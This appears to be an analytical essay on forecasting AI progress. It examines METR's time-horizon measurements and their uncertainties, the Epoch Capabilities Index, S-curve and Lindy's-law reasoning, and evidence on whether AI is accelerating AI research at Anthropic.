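A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only half an hour for a task that takes a person two hours. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

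METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do half of everything people do in two hours. The people METR times are also new to the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who works on the same software every day might finish in a fraction of the time. For this reason among others, METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs.

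A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length often succeeds every time at some of them and fails every time at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each attempt were an independent toss of a weighted coin. Because models fail at some tasks every time, retrying helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. In that case, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time.

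### The trend from March 2025 to November 2026

The first version of the chart, from March 2025, showed the time horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, partly because the earliest models kept their old estimates. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024, from 109 days to 89.

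Models soon became too capable for this collection of tasks too. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next update came on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and included tasks estimated to take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Faisal adds that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

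A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 in one year (2^(12/7)) and about 11 in two. One that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of about 10 in one year (2^(12/3.6)) and about 100 in two.

| Version of the chart | Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 7-fold |
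| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The November figure is about twice as fast as the original trend. It lies between the two January estimates, so it does not show a new acceleration in 2026. It suggests that progress sped up around 2023 or 2024 and has stayed fast since. The estimates also depend heavily on the starting date. In the table, the same tasks gave sevenfold or seventeenfold growth a year, depending on whether the 2023 models were included.

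This record is strong evidence that capability is rising quickly, at least on tasks of this kind. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Less than four years later, models had reached a horizon of a work week, which is 600 times as long. A sceptic who accepts METR's method can still argue that this growth will stop or that it matters less than it seems, but can't deny that it has happened.

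### How accurate the estimates are

The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the chart suggests. In January, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a horizon of about 5.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

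The intervals are so wide because the collection has few long tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, its results provide little evidence of the task length at which its chance of success would fall to 50%. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January version, and relied on estimates for the rest. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, points out that a model can gain a much longer horizon by getting a few long tasks right, whether through luck or through training that fits the test too closely. With the new tasks in METR's revision, the estimated horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed.

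Some of the answers may already be in the models' training data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* finds some risk of this for almost two thirds of the tasks that METR took from HCAST, one of its three sources, and says that solutions to about a third are available in that data. Memorised answers would make the measured horizons too long. They would distort the doubling time only if newer models had memorised more than older ones. This is possible, but the share of tasks at risk does not show whether they did.

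Transformer is more concerned about how METR's colleagues timed the human attempts. Later in November 2026, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such errors could matter in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculating the results to allow for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but allowing for failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

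The doubling time is more reliable because an error that affects every task equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress, which matters for estimates of what a model can do today but hardly changes a five-year projection. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short relative to those for easy tasks, so recent models' horizons would also be too short and the true trend would be faster than the chart shows.

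Nguyen and Fithian tested a different assumption in METR's formula, that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, they replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve shared by all the models. In a second version, they also gave each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of the same length could differ. They sorted the tasks into five groups, keeping related tasks together, and used four groups at a time to predict results on the fifth. Both versions predicted results more accurately than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures.

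Their curve is almost flat between about two and 30 minutes. Within that range, longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so a small improvement can raise a model's horizon from three minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase and looks just as large on METR's chart, but it requires a much bigger improvement.

This correction barely changes the overall trend, which the two statisticians do not challenge. It mainly affects older models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. When the statisticians plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's chart. They are more worried about how adding longer tasks will affect the measurements. The existing tasks went up to about 30 hours, and longer ones may not follow the same line. Horizons could rise sharply with little real progress if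 the curve has another flat stretch, or stall while models keep improving if it has a steep one. A horizon of several weeks will therefore be harder to interpret than one of several hours.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time, and avoids these problems because it doesn't use human time. Like Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, it uses item-response theory, a family of methods developed for exams that estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together.

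Researchers can compare models that took different tests if another model took both. Suppose an older model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, while a newer model takes only the new one and scores 60%. The older model's results show how much harder the new benchmark is, so one can infer that the newer model would have scored close to 100% on the old one. Chains of such comparisons can link models released years apart, even though researchers stop using benchmarks once the best models get nearly everything right.

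A score has no meaning outside the index, and a score 3% higher does not make a model 3% more capable. If ability rises by equal steps each year, the index climbs in a straight line. But in METR's formula the logarithm of the horizon is *α*/*β*, so as long as *β* stays the same, those steps multiply the horizon by the same factor each year. A straight line on the index would therefore not show that progress was slower than METR's chart suggests.

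METR used the index to reach the finding Williams cites, that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a wide confidence interval, from about 1.3 to three times the earlier rate. Outsiders also cannot check much of METR's case that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

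### Best performance and consistency

Time horizons and the Epoch index both score a model higher for solving harder problems, but neither is designed to measure whether it still makes mistakes on easy ones. A consistency test would give a model several slightly different versions of the same easy question and count the question as solved only if every answer was right.

Small error rates add up over a long piece of work. Suppose a model gets simple steps right 97% of the time and its errors are independent. It will get five steps in a row right about 86% of the time, but 20 in a row only 54% of the time. An agent can recover from some mistakes by checking its work, but it may not notice others, such as a misread chart. A model can therefore have a long time horizon and still need a person to check its work.

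### Tasks that need judgement

A computer has to be able to score METR's tasks and most benchmarks, and better statistics cannot remove this limitation. Reinforcement learning, which trains models on the outcomes of their own attempts, has produced much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes months to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research. The tests may therefore concentrate on the kinds of work where AI companies can most easily improve their models.

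METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers (METR, 2026). METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development but thought it unlikely. The evidence for the improvement came mainly from a single task, along with information from Anthropic, which also had the chance to review and edit METR's summary.

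The November update added tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful.

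Accounts of the grades differ, however. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar, which contradicts the grade for Opus 5.5. If Newsroom America's more detailed account is right, models improved a great deal at this in one year but still produced nothing that METR wanted to use. Both could be true because a design could be slightly above METR's bar and still not be worth using.

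Older evidence suggests that automatic scoring overstates what AI can do. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with a fuller assessment of agents' work on real open-source software, and agents did substantially worse on the latter. Missing background information probably did not cause the gap, because METR had read every task and was confident that agents could solve them without private knowledge. Similarly, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that models did less well on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks.

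Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure this gap using data that OpenAI and Google have released on research work inside the companies. He compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in that work with the length METR's chart would suggest. METR has not tested all the models, so he uses time horizons estimated from their scores on the Epoch index. These estimates are 33 times as long as the same models' horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the best models as of 1 September, the estimate is 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google by Naam's ratios.

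The gap is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is doubtful. The longer horizons in the comparison were converted rather than measured directly, and Anthropic has not published comparable data. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Even a modest share of impossible tasks would greatly shorten an 80% horizon. The hypothetical model in the table, for example, has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If 15% of tasks were impossible at any length, the model would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its horizon would drop to about five minutes. An effect of that size would explain a factor of five in Naam's 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of nearly seven unexplained.

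Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that sceptics who point to such gaps confuse AI being worse at some tasks with AI not improving at them. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and he has found almost no kind of task on which it isn't improving quickly. One of his examples is LMCA, a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments in fields such as philosophy and decision theory. He thinks tasks differ only by degree in how easy they are to check, so the usual training methods still work on those that are harder to check but take longer. He also thinks some of what models learn from mathematics and code carries over to these tasks. He allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly.

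Todd and Naam could both be right about where things stand today, because a large gap in horizons can mean only a short delay if growth is fast. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the horizon on real research work doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach the level the conversions now give in about a year and a half. If it doubles once a year, that will take five years, which is the whole of the near term.

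They disagree about which of these is closer to the truth. The grades for designing tests support Todd's view, though they cover only one kind of task over one year. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies, but four months is a short time over which to measure growth. According to Newsroom America, Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. For now, those who emphasise the trend have good measurements of fast growth on checkable tasks, and sceptics have good evidence of a large gap on other tasks, but neither side has a reliable doubling time for work that depends on judgement.

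## When a trend can be expected to continue

METR's chart shows how fast models improved up to November 2026. The simplest way to forecast 2028 or 2031 from it is to extrapolate, which means assuming that the recent rate of growth will hold. Extrapolation requires no theory of why something grows, and it often works over short periods because most of the causes of last year's growth are still there this year. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) cites the usual advice to forecasters to use a simple trend unless there is strong evidence against it.

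A forecaster can instead start from base rates, meaning how often something has happened in comparable cases, or build a causal model of the growth. Suppose a new virus has infected 300 people and cases double every week. Extrapolation gives 600 cases next week and about 1.2 million in twelve weeks. The base rate is the share of earlier outbreaks that became pandemics, which is low. A causal model includes how many people each patient infects, how quickly, and how many people are still susceptible. Extrapolation is hard to beat for next week's cases, but it can't give the final total, because an exponential never levels off. Only the causal model accounts for the shortage of people left to infect, which will end the growth.

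Extrapolation failed for the air speed record. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Scott Alexander, May 2026) describes how the record rose for decades as engineers moved from propellers to turbojets and then to faster engines. It stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when the last kind of engine reached its limit and nobody wanted to pay for a better one. An engineer who knew that limit and an economist who knew what governments would pay for could have predicted the stop, which the record's past growth did not indicate.

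### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

A quantity that grows exponentially at a rate *k* follows *y*(*t*) = *C* e^(*kt*), and its doubling time is ln 2 / *k*. The simplest equation for growth towards a ceiling *L* is

d*y*/d*t* = *k* *y* (1 − *y*/*L*)

While *y* is tiny compared with *L*, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is almost exactly exponential. As *y* approaches *L*, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The solution is the logistic curve, the most common type of S-curve, which statisticians also call a sigmoid:

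*y*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

At time *t*₀, the inflection point, the curve has reached half its ceiling and growth begins to slow. The exponential that matches its early part is *E*(*t*) = *L* e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)). Dividing the S-curve by this exponential gives

*y* / *E* = 1 / (1 + *E*/*L*)

The gap between them therefore depends only on how close the exponential is to the ceiling. The table shows the gap for a quantity that doubles every four months, about as fast as time horizons have grown recently.

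| Exponential as a share of the ceiling | How far the S-curve is below it | Months after the 10% mark |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0 |
| 25% | 20% | 5 |
| 50% | 33% | 9 |
| 100% | 50% | 13 |
| 200% | 67% | 17 |
| 400% | 80% | 21 |

A 9% gap is too small to detect in data as uncertain as METR's. Even a 50% gap, equivalent to models arriving four months late, is no larger than the uncertainty about a single model. The two gaps are thirteen months apart, so a trend can look intact little more than a year before its inflection point. Researchers would probably need several more models after that point to be sure the trend had changed.

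Better measurements would not fully solve this problem. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-curves that are purely exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Below that point, no one could tell whether the ceiling was near or far, even with unlimited, error-free data. Their realistic example is the spread of new products. The first buyers are enthusiasts, and if everyone else behaves differently, forecasters cannot use sales to enthusiasts to predict how many people will eventually buy.

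Forecasters who fit S-curves to unfinished growth also tend to place the inflection point too close to the present. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates, the estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real one arrived. Real forecasters have made the same mistake. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, and a growing number of new papers predicted an imminent peak. A paper from July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million Covid infections worldwide. By the following year, the actual number was already at least ten times as high.

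### The Pennsylvania preprint

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a University of Pennsylvania preprint, is a recent attempt of this kind. Hammond uses it as an example of exponential blindness. It fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. The new fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint came out.

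The results probably differ because the two teams counted errors differently. METR works with the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error matters equally for an early model and a late one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so a 10% error on a two-hour horizon (12 minutes) counts nine times as much as missing GPT-4's whole four-minute horizon. The last few models therefore largely determined the shape of the curve, and their horizons rose nearly in a straight line over that short period.

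The fitted curve also implied a low ceiling. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which the fit placed in June 2025. The best horizons then were between one and about two hours, so the ceiling was probably around four hours at most. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the same week, exceeded that with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. METR's revised set of tasks had raised some horizons, including GPT-5's by 55%, but adjusting for an increase of that size would still leave Opus 4.6 at nearly eight hours.

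In the preprint's other model, a language model's ability is the product of two technologies, the base model and the training that teaches it to reason before it answers. Each follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves, spaced out in time, keeps growing rapidly until the last one passes its inflection point, though at a gradually declining rate. In their fit, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. After that, progress would level off unless someone made another breakthrough of the same size.

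This forecast failed too, since METR's November 2026 update shows no such levelling off. The exponential that Ge and colleagues were criticising was also wrong, but it was too low rather than too high. Doubling every seven months from a little over two hours in August 2025 would have given a horizon of roughly ten hours by November 2026, whereas the best models had reached about forty.

Ge and colleagues presented a plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a rebuttal of METR, and noted that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. A better test is to withhold some of the data from the fitting and see which curve predicts it. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with four measures of capability, including its own index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Three of the four showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models.

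That result contradicts the preprint's dates but fits its general idea well. If progress comes from a series of technologies, each with its own limits, it appears to accelerate when a new one arrives. The air speed record rose this way with each new type of engine, until no new type followed. In that case, a forecast of AI progress depends on whether researchers will keep finding new methods, which we can't learn from a curve fitted to past horizons.

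### Forecasting a trend nobody understands

In his essay, Alexander lists the preprint first among mistaken predictions that growth or decline was about to level off. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to stabilise, but the rates kept falling. Year after year, official forecasters also wrongly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off. Alexander accepts the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, but says that growth need not slow just when someone analyses it.

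A list of failures cannot show how often such predictions fail, because nobody has compiled the plateaus that people called correctly. Alexander's more useful proposal is a default for cases where the causes are unknown. It is Lindy's law, the rule that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The reasoning is that a random moment is unlikely to fall right at the end of a long period. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted *a* years has this chance of lasting at least *x* more:

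*P* = *a* / (*a* + *x*)

He dates rapid progress in AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within the next two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%. He argues that anyone who expects an earlier end should either present a causal model or explain why they reject this default.

A reader in the Hacker News discussion of the essay, also titled *The sigmoids won't save you*, objected that one cannot apply Lindy's law "as if trends are static objects". This is a serious problem, because the answer depends on what one counts as the trend. The growth in time horizons since 2024 is much faster than the growth since 2019, and Anthropic's latest speed-up began only in October 2025. The same formula gives these results for each, with rounded ages:

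| Trend | Age | Chance of lasting 2 more years | Chance of lasting 5 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress since 2019 | 7 years | 78% | 58% |
| Faster growth in time horizons since 2024 | 3 years | 60% | 38% |
| Anthropic's faster pace since October 2025 | 1 year | 33% | 17% |

Lindy's law therefore supports continued progress more strongly than progress at the newest and fastest rate. Even for the trend since 2019, it implies a 42% chance of a break within five years. A break could also mean faster progress, which is how the original seven-month doubling time ended after about five years.

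### What drives the trend

Forecasters know some of the causes of AI progress, so they can do better than Lindy's law. Companies train models with more computing power each year, and their researchers find methods that get more out of the same chips. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has called such methods "compute multipliers". Multiplying training compute by these efficiency gains gives "effective compute", the computing power a company would have needed to get the same result with older methods. Money pays for the chips, the researchers and their experiments.

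A common view is that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same amount of ability. Ability is then *A* = *a* + *b* ln *R*, where *R* is effective compute. If *R* grows exponentially at a yearly rate *g*, ln *R* rises by *g* each year and ability rises by *bg*. Progress is steady because companies use exponentially more resources. A steady rise in ability corresponds to a time horizon that keeps doubling, as it does on the Epoch index.

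On this view, the rate of progress depends on how fast the inputs grow, so a slowdown in the inputs would slow progress at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods add a factor of 2.5, so that effective compute grows tenfold. Suppose also that the time horizon grows tenfold a year, which is about the rate in METR's November update.

| Inputs | Growth of effective compute in a year | Doubling time of the horizon | Growth of the horizon in five years |
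|---|---|---|---|
| Everything continues | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 100,000-fold |
| Training compute only doubles each year | 5-fold | 5 months | about 3,000-fold |
| Training compute stops growing | 2.5-fold | 9 months | about 100-fold |
| Training compute stops growing and methods improve 1.5-fold a year | 1.5-fold | 20 months | about 8-fold |

If the horizon starts at one work week, it reaches about eight weeks by the end of 2031 in the last row and about two years in the row above it. In the first row it reaches roughly two thousand years, so the measure would have stopped making sense long before then. Ability keeps rising in every row, so a slowdown in spending would look more like a change of slope than the top of an S-curve.

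Spending can't keep growing rapidly for long. The $250 billion that technology companies planned for infrastructure in 2025 would become $8 trillion in 2030 if it doubled every year, or around 7% of the world's present output. If it tripled every year, it would pass $60 trillion. Computing power can grow faster than spending because chips improve, but investors still have to expect a return. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue means more money for compute. By his figures, the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Whether that continues depends on customers and can't be determined from capability measurements.

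Reinforcement learning may have given progress a temporary boost. On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, the commenter popst argues that companies have been expanding expensive methods from a very low starting point. A method that uses 1% of a fixed training budget can grow a hundredfold before it uses the whole budget. After that, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. If much of the acceleration since 2024 came from this expansion, it should fade as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of the budget. The commenter also notes that the Epoch index began to rise faster at least 18 months before AI coding tools could help researchers much, so those tools cannot have caused the speed-up.

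### How much AI speeds up AI research

Coding tools have since become much better, and AI itself may now be an important cause of progress. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside study of whether it is. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

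| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as the earlier pace would have produced in two. METR suggests two explanations for why the figure across all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' are.

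METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Taken literally, this would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. But METR thinks AI was less important when the speed-up began in late 2025, and says AI cannot yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

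The evidence that Anthropic removed includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz takes the public report to be only the part of a stronger case that METR was allowed to make. But METR states that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. It is also unclear which conclusion would have served Anthropic's interests. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was about to sell shares to the public, while its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down.

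The benchmark scores could also mean that Anthropic made one large jump and then progressed at about its earlier rate. Its Claude Mythos Preview, announced in spring 2026, scored far above earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the rise in index score into nearly three doublings of the time horizon within two months, and considers extra training compute as a possible cause. A jump that came from training a bigger model would be little evidence of AI's help with research. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit this account, but says that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. A reader, dprkay (2026), replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That would still be an acceleration, though a smaller one than METR's main estimate.

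Computing power for experiments could also explain part of the speed-up. This is different from the training compute that METR ruled out, because researchers use it to test ideas before the final training run. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more of it, argues Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

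(labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

If both inputs double, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only about half of the gain. Allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI is responsible for less than 50% of the acceleration.

The other evidence is mixed. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the gain is still large. Using standard economic models and assuming that the code is as good as before, he calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree (Kwa 2026).

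METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment that avoids the problem of counting code. Researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from the newer model alone. However, this was a pilot with a single task, and AI does best at easily measured work like making a script faster.

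Together, this evidence makes it likely that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, probably by more than most people expected a year ago. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The evidence does not establish that AI has doubled the pace.

### Whether the speed-up will compound

Recursive self-improvement requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough that the next one takes less time, so a faster but steady pace is not enough. Suppose a company now needs six months for what used to be a year's progress. If that time stays the same, five such steps take 30 months. If each step takes 20% less time than the one before, they take about 20 months, and the pace keeps rising. If each takes 25% longer because the remaining ideas are harder to find, they take 49 months. The three cases are identical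 through the first step, which is roughly where METR's data end.

Ajeya Cotra thinks researchers must already be working much faster than the doubling suggests. She took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and saw only the public version. Her calculation starts with effective compute, which grows through more training compute and better software. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, and growth in training compute has not sped up, software must improve three times as fast for the overall growth rate to double. If software supplied two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.

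Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If compute grows no faster than before, a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A tenfold gain here means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in one, including thinking and meetings, not that there are ten times as many employees.

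The figure of ten depends heavily on the assumption about compute. If compute for experiments sped up in the same proportion as labour, as Tadepalli thinks Anthropic had reason to arrange, labour would need to increase only two- or threefold, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which matches her estimate well. But when Anthropic relied on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions, and the unreliability of people's answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely at the time.

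Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. This extends a trend that is about a year old and assumes that the feedback is strong enough. Todd gets a somewhat later date by extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does. Mowshowitz quotes him as expecting Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and to be plausibly close to doing all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz estimates from METR's findings that events are several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

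The economic researcher Tom Davidson separates two conclusions that such forecasts often combine. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds the evidence strong that AI will soon be able to do all the work of AI research, but only moderate that progress will then keep accelerating without more chips. He divides the feedback into three stages:

1. More capable models do more, and better, research work.
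2. The extra work produces more research overall, even if the supply of compute for experiments does not keep up.
3. More research produces more capable models, although the easiest ideas have gone.

Davidson thinks the METR findings greatly strengthen the case that better models do more research work, since a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour. He is less sure how far extra labour can help without extra compute. Some economists had expected a shortage of compute to cancel most of the benefit, and he takes the doubled pace as evidence that it has not done so. A shortage could still have that effect later, especially if many of the best ideas only work, or can only be discovered, in very large training runs. He has become only slightly more optimistic about the difficulty of finding new ideas.

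Tadepalli's objection weakens the compute part of this argument. Davidson assumes that labour sped up while compute did not. If Anthropic also greatly increased its compute for experiments, it avoided the shortage by buying more chips, and its progress is little evidence of what would happen without them. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the material that Anthropic removed includes METR's details on bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether that conclusion depends on a growing supply of chips.

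Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automated AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence. METR's findings cannot settle this because they concern well-specified tasks, where researchers who use AI to improve AI may make the fastest gains. An AI company could double its pace on such tasks again and still find that its models improved slowly at the research judgement needed for AI to keep improving AI.

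Davidson believes that whether progress would keep accelerating "could go either way", but he expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if the feedback were too weak to sustain further acceleration. Five years at that pace would bring as much progress as ten to fifteen years at the earlier rate.

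## Forecasts by panels and surveys, checked against outcomes

Testing whether people expect too little of AI requires predictions made beforehand, because it is easy to say in hindsight that a trend was bound to continue. Since 2016, researchers have collected thousands of predictions from AI scientists, skilled forecasters and the public, and enough time has passed to check some of them against what happened.

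### How to score a forecast

For yes-or-no questions, researchers usually calculate a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not

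A forecaster's overall score is the average across all the questions. Anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time. Forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they believe. If events of a certain kind happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who says 80% will average 0.16, one who says 50% will average 0.25, and one who says 99% will average about 0.20.

A good score requires resolution as well as calibration. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes resolution as giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every morning would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

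Many questions about AI ask for a number or a date. Forecasters then give a median, which they think is as likely to be too high as too low, and often a range that they are, say, 80% sure will contain the outcome. Across many separate questions, about half the outcomes should fall on each side of the medians, and about 80% should fall inside the ranges.

### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

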